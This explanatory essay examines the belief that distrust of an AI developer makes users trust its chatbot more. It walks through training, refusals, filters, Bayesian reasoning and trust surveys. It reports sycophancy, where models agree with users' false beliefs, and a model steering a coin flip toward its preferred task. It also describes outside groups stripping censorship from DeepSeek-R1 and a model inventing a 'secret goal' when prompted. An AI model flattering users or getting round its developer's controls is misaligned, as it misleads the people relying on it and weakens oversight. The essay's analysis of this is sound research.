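# When distrust of AI developers makes users trust the model itself more

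## What the belief is, and how a chatbot comes to say what it says

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini is a product that lets people use a large language model, a computer system that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. The developer is the company that trains the model and offers it to the public, such as OpenAI for ChatGPT or Google for Gemini. Some people seem to trust the chatbot even though they distrust its developer. They think that the model picked up truths the developer wants to hide, and that these sometimes come out by accident or in answer to a clever question. For people who hold this suppressed-truth belief, distrust of the developer can become a reason to trust the model more.

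The belief is a folk theory, an informal explanation that users build of how a system works and why it behaves as it does. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) points out that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person, and that researchers and policymakers hold folk theories about these systems too. *Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus groups with laypeople and found that they built such theories from technical terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", from their own trials with chatbots and from comparisons with familiar things. For the suppressed-truth belief, the comparison is probably with an employee who knows what goes on in the firm and has orders not to talk about it.

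In an invented example, Dana suspects that the company behind her chatbot secretly sells its users' chat logs. She asks the chatbot, which replies that it cannot comment on the company's internal practices. She then writes, "We both know the company sells the logs, so just answer yes or no." The chatbot answers yes. Dana thinks the refusal came from the company and the "yes" from the model itself. She finds the "yes" more believable because it hurts the company. That makes it look like a statement against interest, one that people often believe more because it harms the speaker or the speaker's side.

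### What counts as the reversal

Dana distrusts the company and trusts the model, but the two attitudes could be unconnected. The reversal is the causal claim that lower trust in the developer produces higher trust in its model. It would hold for Dana if coming to think well of the company, with nothing else changed, made her trust the model less. The test should look at her trust in the model generally, on medicine or history as well as on chat logs, because a better opinion of the company would make this particular "yes" harder to believe whatever she thought of the model.

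Many apparent cases of the reversal fail this test. Dana's brother thinks as badly of the company as Dana does, but he trusts the chatbot because it has helped him with his tax return three years in a row, and he would trust it just as much if a charity had made it.

Other people turn to machines because they distrust people, including doctors and journalists, and give no special thought to the developer. Some of them score high on conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to explain events by the secret plans of powerful groups. That trait may well go along with distrust of AI companies, but it is not a measure of that distrust. Distrust of people also doesn't seem to push the average person towards machines. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological literature, reports that people who generally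 trust others more also tend to trust automation more, with a correlation of about 0.45 in England and weaker correlations in Germany and Singapore.

Finally, many people use the chatbot because they find it useful, which doesn't reliably show that they trust it. Everett and colleagues describe evidence that people can call an AI untrustworthy and still revise their moral judgements on its advice.

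### How a reply is produced, and where a developer can hold something back

To train a model, the developer gathers a very large collection of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model learns from this text how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens before it. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write this as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far. To produce a reply, the system draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats.

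Training leaves the model with traces of what people had written about chat logs: privacy policies, reports of data scandals, angry forum posts, novels about sinister technology firms. A sales contract in the company's files would not be among them unless someone published it or the developer trained the model on its own confidential papers, which it would have little reason to do. Lin distinguishes what training has encoded in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) from the text of the current conversation and from records that the product keeps outside the model, which include stored chat logs. Even if the developer later trained a model on those logs, they would show what users typed, not who bought the logs. So the model may contain nothing to suppress on the question Dana cares about.

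A developer can already withhold information at this stage by leaving texts out of the training data. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of moderation and censorship, lists the selection of training data as one of four places where restriction can happen, along with later training, prompt design and separate safeguards. Because the model was never trained on the omitted material, users can't bring it out by rephrasing their questions.

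The developer then trains the model further, towards behaviour it prefers. It shows the model examples of good replies, and it has people rate or compare replies so that training can make the favoured kind more probable. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written for the developer Anthropic, describes the result as the refinement of one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a model learns to imitate from text. At this stage a developer can teach refusals, in which the model declines all or part of a request. This training changes the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skills, which is why Lin counts the picture of it as a lid on a neutral container among the six misconceptions. The model was not neutral before this training either, since the original texts had their own slants and omissions.

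When the chatbot goes into service, the developer usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's conversation that the user usually can't see. It could include an instruction not to discuss the company's data practices. It might also contain facts that the public does not have. If it contained a confidential note about log sales, Dana's "yes" could be a real leak, but most suspicions of this kind come with no evidence that such a note exists.

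A chatbot may also have filters, which are programs separate from the model that check the user's message or the reply and can block either. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose official app interrupts or overwrites replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. R1 is censored partly by such filters and partly in its weights. DeepSeek published the weights, and outside groups have altered them so that the model answers the political questions and largely keeps its other abilities. Some groups trained it on uncensored answers, which may have taught the model what it then said. Others removed the parameters most closely tied to the censorship, and their results are better evidence that the model already had the knowledge. People who hold the suppressed-truth belief are therefore right that a developer can keep a model from saying what it has learned, and that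 outsiders can sometimes undo this. But the answers recovered from R1 concerned public events that thousands of texts describe, not private information such as a company's unpublished contracts.

A refusal alone does not show which of these causes produced it. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) lists ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests as typical triggers. Dana's chatbot might decline because it has no information or because of a rule, and the wording may not tell her which. Marks and colleagues advise developers to train a model to admit that it may not reveal something rather than feign ignorance. They argue that rewarding a false "I don't know" would make the Assistant a character more willing to lie. This seems right as advice on honesty, but "I can't say" strongly suggests to a suspicious user that there is something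 to reveal.

A dialogue in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) resembles Dana's. The model told its user that it had no access to internal documents and was restricted from judging whether its own company's conduct was legal. The paper treats this as avoidance linked to policy. That may be right, but this is one dialogue, and a model generates its account of its own restrictions by the same process as the rest of its text.

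### What the user's own words do

The last influence on the model's answer is the conversation itself. In her second message, Dana told the model what she believed and what answer she wanted. Models tend to agree with users or say what they seem to want, a tendency usually called sycophancy.

In *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions. They asked each question alone and then with a right or wrong opinion attached, in 21 different wordings. Every model did best with a right opinion and worst with a wrong one. The wording that lowered accuracy most presented the opinion as shared: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" When X was wrong, average accuracy fell to 0.28, which was 0.29 below the score for the question alone. Dana's "we both know" is similar. Her switch from a question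 to an assertion probably mattered too, since *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which sycophancy was much higher when users didn't phrase their message as a question. The drop might be smaller in a leading commercial chatbot, because Seo and colleagues used openly available models and short-answer quiz questions, and larger models resisted wrong opinions better. But a model may have learned the answer to a quiz question, whereas it has little information about secret log sales to weigh against the user's certainty.

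None of this requires a motive. In *Complacent, Not Sycophantic*, Germani and Spitale (2026) object to the word "sycophancy" because a sycophant flatters to gain something, and a model has nothing to gain. They trace the behaviour to what training rewards. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, became unusually flattering after an update, and they report that human raters had favoured cheerful and supportive answers and that training had followed the ratings. Dana takes the chatbot's "yes" for an escape from the developer's training, but that training may well have produced it.

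Her rephrasing was mild. A jailbreak is a prompt or modification meant to make a model ignore its developer's restrictions, such as a request to play a character who has no rules. A successful jailbreak shows that a restriction existed and failed, but not that the text that follows is true.

### Why there is no second speaker behind the reply

In the process just described, one model produces both the refusal and the confession, from different preceding text. Dana's reading assumes two speakers, with the company refusing and the model confessing. Shanahan and colleagues, writing about models that have not yet had the later training, say that a jailbreak does not expose an entity with its own agenda, and that there is no "true authentic voice" to expose.

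They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, then gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits its earlier answers. If the user has it generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits. The chatbot was composing answers consistent with its earlier ones, without having chosen an object. They note that a model that writes hidden notes before replying could record an object there, and many current models do write such notes. Dana could try a similar test by having the chatbot regenerate its "yes" several times. If she got a "no", she would learn something about how firm the "yes" was. A run of "yes" would prove little, because each reply would still be answering her leading question.

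An experiment by Marks and colleagues comes even closer to her situation. They started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about taking care not to reveal its secret goal, then let the model continue. It wrote that the goal was making paperclips, the stock goal of runaway machines in writing about AI. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the model's later training had instilled this goal. The prompt implied a secret, and the model supplied one from the text it was first trained on. Technology companies that sell their users' data are hardly rarer in that text than machines that make paperclips.

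Still, even with "one speaker", a model can say things that don't match what it has learned. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to see whether it represented statements as true or false. Prompting made the models assert the characters' outdated beliefs with little change in that internal representation. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may pick up something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Researchers can therefore measure a gap between a model's output and its stored knowledge, but in Dana's case either answer could be the role-played one, including the "yes".

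Whether anything with its own aims sits behind the Assistant is an open question. Marks and colleagues set out a range of views, from a model that only simulates characters to an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. In one experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a *user's* message in which a coin flip would decide between a task it prefers and a harmful one. It gave the outcome leading to the preferred task 88 per cent of the time and the other outcome 1 per cent, while the model before later training showed no such preference. So something does operate outside the Assistant's own lines. But this preference appeared with the developer's training, which makes it an odd candidate for an uncensored self. An alien agent, if there were one, would also have no obvious reason to be candid with Dana.

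### Trust in the model and trust in the developer

Dana's attitude concerns both the chatbot and its developer, and trust in each has several parts. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at the AI developer Google DeepMind, distinguish trust in an assistant from trust in the company that makes it. Within each, they separate competence from alignment with the user's values and interests, which includes integrity and benevolence. Everett and colleagues likewise distinguish trust in performance from moral trust, which includes sincerity. For the suppressed-truth belief, the most convenient terms are competence, honesty and goodwill.

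Dana rates the company low on honesty and goodwill. She must still think it fairly competent, since she believes it built a model that knows the truth, but not quite competent enough to keep the model quiet. She mainly trusts the model to be honest, at least when nobody is holding it back. A questionnaire with only the question "do you trust this chatbot?" would not distinguish this trust from her brother's confidence in the chatbot's arithmetic.

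Some users do not separate the chatbot from its developer. *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people in the United States who had tried to book a hotel through Gemini and ChatGPT, and who were asked to draw where their data went. With Gemini, eight participants carried their attitude to Google over to the chatbot, and four of these saw the two as a single entity. One man refused to give Gemini his payment details because of Google's record on privacy. This is the ordinary form of trust transfer, in which trust or distrust of one party carries over to another. Four others did not extend their trust in Google to Gemini. The remaining nine did not take Google into account, and none of the 21 took OpenAI into account with ChatGPT. The interviews touched on trust in the developer to handle personal data, but not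 to provide honest answers, so they cannot rule out the reversal, in which distrust of the developer increases trust in the model. However, none of the four patterns the paper describes includes it, and it could not occur in users who never think of the company, because they have no distrust of it.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

The reversal is a claim that distrust of a developer causes people to trust its model more, so experiments test it most directly. A researcher can give a random half of the participants bad news about a developer and then measure how much everyone trusts its model. Older experiments on censored messages and distrusted sources can show whether the psychology behind the reversal exists elsewhere, but their participants were not judging a chatbot. Experiments in which chatbots argue about conspiracy theories show whether suspicious people will listen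 to a machine, but they give little evidence of why unless the researchers also measured what participants thought of the developer.

Surveys cover far more people and can show whether those who distrust AI companies trust chatbots more or less than others do, but they cannot by themselves distinguish Dana from her brother. It also matters whether the researchers asked people about their attitudes or observed their behavior, since Everett and colleagues find that the two often differ.

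Interviews and online forums would show the suppressed-truth belief in people's own words, along with their reasons for it, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Nor can the belief be reliably inferred from behaviour alone. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that many people jailbreak chatbots to explore boundaries or for entertainment, as well as to get information the chatbot refuses to give. People can also explain the same behaviour in very different ways. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot replies, the theories users formed shaped whether they blamed the model, its designers or themselves.

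Audits, in which researchers put the same questions to many models and record what each one withholds, test the premise of the belief but not its psychology. Case reports of chatbots that seemed to speak against their developers can show that such replies occur and how some users took them, though the incidents that become public are usually the striking ones. Whether Dana *ought* to believe her chatbot is a question for probability theory. The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the chatbot's "yes" is if the company sells the logs than if it does not. A leading question pushes this ratio towards one, where the answer carries no information about whether the company sells them.

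## When a model's admission or refusal would count as evidence

Dana believes the "yes" because she thinks the truth slipped past the company. Written out as an argument, her reasoning has four premises:

1. The developer would suppress the claim.
2. The model has the information.
3. The model has escaped the developer's control at this moment.
4. What the model then says follows the truth and not the user's wishes.

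If all four hold, the "yes" is good evidence that the company sells the chat logs.

### Testing the four premises

A company has a reason to keep its chatbot from discussing the sale of users' logs whether or not it sells them, so Dana can infer little from such a restriction. A company that secretly sold logs would not want its chatbot to reveal this, which makes the first premise plausible, and Dana's distrust makes it more so. But a company that had never sold a log would not want its chatbot to confess to it either. It might object even more, because the confession would be false as well as damaging.

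A developer can also want silence without having a secret, because a speaker may not know what the audience wants to hear. A politician may hold back old tax returns because some voters would admire a high income, while others would prefer a low one that justified paying little tax. *Silence is Safest* (2018) treats this uncertainty as one of two elements that together produce silence. A developer whose users disagree about politics faces the same uncertainty on many subjects.

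Whether the model has the information depends on the kind of claim. It probably has the facts about a famous massacre, but not about a secret contract with a data broker. Claims about the model itself, such as "my developer trained me to take its side", are harder to classify, because one might expect a model to be the best source on itself.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested that expectation on 12 models. They measured behaviour in nine evaluations, including how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, and asked each model to predict its own rates. When the models had only a description of the situation, the correlation between prediction and behaviour was close to zero (0.04). Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. But the correlation was about the same (0.28) when the models were asked about "capable AI agents in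 general", and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did. A model that describes its own training may therefore be giving a general account of AI assistants.

Other researchers are more optimistic. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), a study of trained denial in 115 models, cites work in which models accurately described behaviour that their training had instilled. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained models at length on a decision task and found that some came to report their learned preferences accurately without being trained to report anything. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and concludes that any such ability is narrow and unreliable. Even the optimistic results concern a model's knowledge of its own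 tendencies, which would not give Dana's chatbot access to the sales department's files.

For Dana's confession to be a real leak, the developer must control the model well enough to keep the secret from most users, but too poorly to stop Dana from getting it out with one rephrased question. This is possible, since filters miss things and outside groups did recover censored answers from DeepSeek-R1. But the tighter the control, the less a single user can learn from a confession. Suppose that the company does sell the logs and that its control is tight. Of every hundred people who ask, one gets a real leak and five get a "yes" that the model would have produced whether or not the logs were sold. Five of the six confessions are then worthless as evidence, and the person with the real one cannot tell. If control were so loose that fifty people in a hundred got a real leak, a confession would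 be stronger evidence. But the secret would then be widely known, and journalists could look for the buyer without relying on a chatbot.

Dana's conversation gives the least support to the last premise, that the answer follows the truth. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a user who asks "Are movies getting longer, or is it just me?" will probably get agreement, as will a user who asks the same question with "shorter". They also cite *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that when a user simply stated a wrong belief, models agreed 63.7 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 46.6 to 95.1 per cent across seven model families.

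If a model has the information and reports it truthfully, its "yes" is good evidence whether or not the developer wanted silence. The other two premises, the developer's motive and the model's escape, explain why Dana had to press for an answer, but they don't make the answer more accurate. Her distrust of the company bears mainly on the motive.

### How far a "yes" should move Dana

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form it reads:

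odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose Dana initially gives the claim a probability of 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9. She then asks a frank insider, who would say "yes" with probability 0.6 if the company sold the logs and 0.03 if it did not. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.03 = 20, so a "yes" raises the odds to 20 to 9, or about 69 per cent. The table shows the results for this insider and three other sources. All the probabilities are invented.

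| What Dana gets | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" from a frank insider | 0.6 | 0.03 | 20 | 69% |
| "Yes" from a sycophantic model under leading questions | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 11% |
| Refusal from a filter that blocks the topic | 0.9 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 10.5% |
| Refusal from a filter that blocks only true claims | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |

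The sycophantic model's "yes" is almost no evidence that a claim is true. It answers "yes" to true claims more often than the insider does, but it answers "yes" to false claims almost as often as to true ones. If Dana mistakes it for the insider, she becomes 69 per cent confident in the claim when the evidence supports 11 per cent. If she then gets a second "yes" and counts it as independent, her confidence rises to about 98 per cent.

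She could reply that her chatbot *might* be a frank insider. Suppose she puts the chance of that at one in four, and the chance that it is a sycophant at three in four. The "yes" then raises the probability of the claim to only about 13 per cent. It should also lower her confidence that the chatbot is an insider from 25 per cent to about 3, because an insider would seldom confirm an initially improbable claim and a sycophant usually would.

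Batista and Griffiths prove a more general version of this. In their model, a user tells a chatbot their guess, and the chatbot replies with an example chosen to fit it. The user updates as if the example had come from the world. Averaged over all the guesses a user might have made, the probability they assign to each hypothesis is the same after the exchange as before, so a population of such users gets no closer to the truth. Each user, however, grows more confident in their initial guess. The users reason correctly except that they are mistaken about where the examples come from.

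They tested the prediction with 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6, which was that all three were even. When the chatbot gave random even numbers regardless of the participant's guess, 29.5 per cent found the rule. With an unmodified GPT-5.1, only 5.9 per cent did, and it inflated participants' confidence about as much as a chatbot instructed to confirm their guesses. The experiment did not measure distrust of the developer, and a number puzzle is very different from a suspicion about a company, but the results show that an ordinary chatbot can make people more confident without making them more likely to be right.

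Knowing about sycophancy would probably help Dana, but it might not be enough protection. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) simulated users who follow Bayes' rule perfectly. In each of 100 rounds, the user states an opinion and the chatbot either reports a fact at random or flatters the user by picking the reply that best supports the opinion. When the chatbot always flattered, half of the users who did not suspect it became at least 99 per cent sure of a falsehood. Users who knew that the chatbot might flatter did much better, but a chatbot that flattered in 10 to 50 per cent of its replies still misled them more often than an impartial one. Above that range, they could usually detect the flattery and discount it. Restricting the chatbot to true statements did not remove the danger, since it could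 still choose which truths to mention. Real users may do worse than these ideal reasoners.

### Why silence is sometimes bad news

Dana also took the chatbot's first reply, the refusal, as a sign of guilt. A well-known argument in economics supports this kind of suspicion. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that can each hold up to a hundred apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may stay silent but may not lie. If the box held three apples, the seller could gain by saying "at least three", so a seller who says nothing must have an empty box. The same reasoning applies to every vague statement. For example, "at least six" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven". Buyers assume the worst that the seller's words allow, so the seller does best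 by disclosing everything.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them, provided the buyer can detect concealment. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had participants play a simple disclosure game, in which those with unfavourable information tended to withhold it. Without repeated feedback, many of the players on the other side were less suspicious of the silence than the theory predicts.

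The argument requires that the speaker knows the fact, that listeners know the speaker knows it, and that the speaker decides whether to speak based on it. A chatbot's refusal may meet none of these conditions. The model may have no information about log sales, and Dana can't tell whether it does. When buyers are unsure whether a seller knows anything, a seller with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for one with no news. More importantly, the developer may have decided in advance that the model would refuse a whole topic, regardless of which claims about it are true. The filter in the third row of the table works this way and leaves Dana at 10.5 per cent. Milgrom calls a signal neutral if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, and this refusal is close to neutral.

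American government agencies use such a rule openly. The Office of Government Information Services' *NCND/Glomar* (2024) describes how agencies answer some records requests by saying they can "neither confirm nor deny" that the records exist. In these cases the agency ordinarily does not search for the records. The CIA lists ten subjects on which it always gives this reply, including its budget and the names of its staff. In *GREENSPAN VS USA* (2025), the court describes a letter in which the FBI called this reply standard and said it "should not be taken to mean that records do, or do not, exist".

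The "neither confirm nor deny" reply is nicknamed Glomar after a ship that the CIA had used to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. The agency first gave this reply in 1975, when a journalist asked about the ship, and it was hiding a real secret. Readers at the time had not seen the reply used when there was nothing to hide. Readers today can infer much less from it because agencies use it routinely, including about people whom nobody has investigated.

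If the filter instead blocked only true claims, a refusal would raise Dana's belief to 50 per cent, even allowing for the one false claim in ten that the chatbot declines to discuss for some other reason. But to build such a filter, the developer would have to specify which accusations were true, and every refusal would then reveal a secret to anyone who compared it with the answers to false accusations. A competent developer with something to hide would therefore block the whole topic. Dana can check for a selective filter by asking about similar accusations. If the chatbot plainly denies that the company sells voice recordings or location data but refuses to answer about chat logs, the refusal deserves more attention.

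### Statements against interest

The "yes" appeals to Dana partly because it damages the company, and the law gives her instinct some support. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts, but they make an exception for statements against interest. The Supreme Court explained in *Williamson v. United States* that people seldom say things that damage themselves unless they have good grounds to think them true. A New Jersey Courts report quotes a description of such statements as "inherently trustworthy and reliable".

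In Bayesian terms, the speaker's interest lowers the probability of a false confession. Someone who owes a debt might admit it out of honesty or because denial seems hopeless, but someone who doesn't owe it has no reason to. Experiments have tested whether listeners find such statements more convincing, but that is separate from whether the statements are more accurate.

Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, the exception covers only a statement so contrary to the speaker's interest in money or property, or carrying so great a risk of legal liability, that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In a criminal case, a confession to a crime also needs further support, and the court weighs all the circumstances in which the speaker made it. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, quotes a warning from the committee that drafted the rule that a prisoner who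 admits guilt and implicates someone else may want to "curry favor with the authorities", so the admission may not be against the prisoner's interest.

Dana's chatbot is more like that prisoner than like the debtor. Its "yes" implicates the company and gives her the answer she wants. The model doesn't want her favour, but its training affects its reliability in much the same way as wanting it would. An employee who leaked the contract would risk dismissal and perhaps a lawsuit, which is a reason to take the leak seriously. The model risks nothing comparable, because it has no money, property or legal liability to lose.

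The company does have an interest at stake. But Dana can use that interest in her argument only if she treats the company as the speaker, and a company speaking through its chatbot would not authorise the confession. If the model has instead escaped the company's control, the confession harms someone other than the speaker. Her argument therefore assumes that the model speaks for the company when she counts the harm, but that it acts independently when she explains how the confession was made.

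Dana could argue instead that the developer may have trained the model to protect the company, so a confession has to overcome some resistance. Blandfort and Pawar did find a bias of this general kind, in which models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour at about 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI agent. But that bias concerned the model's conduct, not the developer's. Resistance also makes a confession informative only if a true confession is more likely to overcome it than a false one. In this conversation, Dana's insistence overcame it, and she would have insisted just as firmly if she had been wrong.

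### What distrust of the developer does change

Suppose the company publicly denies selling the logs. An honest company might issue that denial with probability 0.05 if it had sold them and 0.98 if it had not, so the denial would lower Dana's estimate that it sold them from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. For a dishonest company, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.98, and her estimate would fall only to 9.7 per cent. Distrust therefore stops the denial from reassuring her, but it doesn't raise her estimate above the original 10 per cent.

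The company's record can also justify a higher starting point. If it has lied about personal data before, Dana might reasonably begin at 30 per cent, and the sycophantic "yes" would then take her to about 32.5 per cent. Nearly all of her suspicion would come from the record, although the conversation may feel like the moment she found out.

Her distrust should make her doubt the chatbot more when it defends the company that trained it. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is still 1.125, though it may seem more convincing next to a "no" that she has learned to discount. On medicine or history, where the company has no secret to protect, the argument gives her no reason to trust the model more, and if she thinks the developer is careless or dishonest, she has some reason to trust it less. It would therefore be a mistake for her to trust the model more in general only because she distrusts the developer.

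### When a slip would be informative

The best defense of the belief is that developers do sometimes suppress what a model has learned, and independent tests can prove it, as with DeepSeek-R1. If auditors have shown that a model contains certain facts and that its developer blocks them, an answer that gets past the block can be good evidence.

Auditors can measure how strong a model's admission is as evidence. They can mix real events that the developer censors with invented events of the same kind, and ask about all of them in the same words. Suppose the model, with its restrictions removed, affirms 80 per cent of the real events and 5 per cent of the invented ones. The likelihood ratio is then 16. If a similar claim from outside the test had a 10 per cent chance of being true, the model's affirmation would raise that to 64 per cent. The ratio would hold only for claims of that kind and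 for that way of asking.

Dana can run a rough version herself. In a fresh conversation, she could write "We both know the company has never sold the logs, so just answer yes or no." In another, she could say the same about something she made up, such as the company's secret ownership of a zinc mine. If the chatbot says "yes" each time, it agrees easily. If it affirms only the log sales, the "yes" is somewhat stronger evidence, though the model may only be reflecting how often people accuse technology companies of selling data.

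She could also ask, without suggesting an answer, for details she can check elsewhere, such as the buyer's name or the date of the sale. If she uses the name to find a public filing that records the sale, the filing is her evidence, and it would be just as good if she had got the name from an anonymous letter.

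## Surveys of trust in chatbots and in the companies behind them

Dana has no good reason to trust her chatbot more on medicine or history just because she distrusts the company, but people may do so anyway. If they do, then in surveys, people who distrust AI companies should trust chatbots more than other people do. The best-known figures that seem to support this come from the Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation. One of the main findings in the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* is that people trust their chatbots but not the companies that produce them.

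### The Global Dialogues of 2025

Zarinah Agnew, the project's research director, reports that 56.6 per cent of participants trusted AI chatbots and 15.5 per cent distrusted them. Only 34.6 per cent trusted AI companies, and 36.9 per cent distrusted them. Faith and community leaders also ranked below chatbots, with 44.2 per cent of participants trusting them. In the project's ranking, only family doctors and public research institutions placed above chatbots.

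Some of the 22-point gap may come from a difference between the two questions. As the Collective Intelligence Project describes them, one was about trusting chatbots to act in the participant's best interests, and the other was about trusting AI companies to do what is right. Dana's brother could easily say that his chatbot acts in his interests, since it helps him with his tax return. To say that AI companies do what is right, he would also have to consider how they treat other people, and include companies he has never dealt with. Both questions were also mainly about goodwill, whereas the suppressed-truth belief is about honesty. Someone could think that a chatbot means well and still doubt what it says about its developer.

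The project's most widely repeated figure, 58 per cent, circulates in two versions. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, an article on the fourth round, reports that 58 per cent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025) repeats this version. Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, a summary of the whole year, instead claims that 58 per cent trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives.

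These are different quantities. The second requires comparing each person's two answers, so it can't be calculated from the totals of 58 and 28. With those totals, the share who trusted the chatbot but not their representatives could be anywhere from 30 to 58 per cent. The first version is very likely correct, because it comes with a matching figure for officials and because 58 is close to the project's other figures for trust in chatbots, 56.6 per cent and, in the summary of the year, 55. Either way, the comparison concerns distrust of politicians, not of AI developers.

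The Collective Intelligence Project's *People are relying on AI for emotional support* gives a lower figure, with 50 per cent trusting their chatbot across three rounds held between March and August 2025. One of these was the fourth round, so if 58 per cent trusted their chatbot in that round, the other two must have averaged about 46 per cent. Trust may have changed that much within five months, or the project may have counted the answers differently. Both the 50 and 58 per cent figures are well above the third or so who trust AI companies.

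The project also reports that the share of participants who agreed that AI could make better decisions for them than their government representatives rose slightly with each round. Its published figures are 37 and 38 per cent. That change is too small to tell from chance, especially given that each round had about 1,000 participants from some 50 to 70 countries. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues*, the organisers collected demographic data through Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and then held online sessions of 15 to 60 minutes.

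The project calls this a representative sample of the globe. Hadfield (2026) is more cautious in *The Global Representativeness Index*, a paper from the project itself. He scores each round from 0 to 1 by how closely its participants match the world's population. The balance of men and women is almost perfect, at 0.99, but the average score falls to 0.34 when participants are divided by country, gender and age at once. An ideally chosen sample of 1,000 could reach about 0.79. People in rural areas are especially underrepresented. Researchers can give more weight to underrepresented groups, but this makes the results less precise. Hadfield calculates that a round is then only as precise as a random sample of about 189 people, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, compared with 3 for a random sample of 1,000. A 22-point gap is too large to dismiss as sampling error, but people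 who join long online sessions about AI may well like chatbots more than their neighbours do.

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study with a better sample, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. They surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, and randomly assigned each person to answer about generative AI (the kind that includes chatbots), AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. This design is good for comparing uses of AI, but the questions about generative AI measure trust in a technology that many companies sell rather than in the respondent's own chatbot. The answers are therefore hard to compare with distrust of a particular developer. The study's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (2025) reports that 66 per cent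 of people regularly use AI on purpose and about half feel that they don't understand it, which leaves a lot of room for folk theories.

### Why a lead for the chatbot is not a reversal

More people can trust a chatbot than trust the company behind it even when distrust of the company goes with less trust in the chatbot, the opposite of what the reversal predicts. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people trust a company, and 34 of them also trust its chatbot. Of the 60 who distrust the company, 30 trust the chatbot. In all, 64 people trust the chatbot, which gives it a 24-point lead over the company, similar to the lead in the Global Dialogues. Yet 85 per cent of those who trust the company trust its chatbot, compared with 50 per cent of those who distrust the company.

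Another 100 people could produce the same totals with the opposite pattern:

| | Trust the chatbot, among the 40 who trust the company | Trust the chatbot, among the 60 who distrust the company | Trust the chatbot, in all | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 34 (85%) | 30 (50%) | 64 | +0.36 |
| Second group | 20 (50%) | 44 (73%) | 64 | −0.24 |

A headline such as "64 per cent trust the chatbot, only 40 per cent the company" could describe a group in which people who distrust the company trust the chatbot less than others do, or one in which they trust it more. Only the second pattern would suggest that distrust of the company increases trust in the chatbot, and even then something else might explain it. For example, people who distrust the company might be younger and use chatbots more.

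Agnew's totals do not show how many people both trust chatbots and distrust AI companies. The 56.6 per cent who trust chatbots and the 36.9 per cent who distrust the companies add up to less than 100 per cent, so the two groups need not overlap. The totals therefore do not establish the Collective Intelligence Project's claim that "the same people who trust AI systems deeply distrust AI companies". At least 22 per cent of participants must have trusted chatbots without trusting the companies, but all of them could have been neutral about the companies. The two groups surely do overlap, but the size of the overlap matters less than whether chatbots are more popular among people who distrust the companies than among people who trust them.

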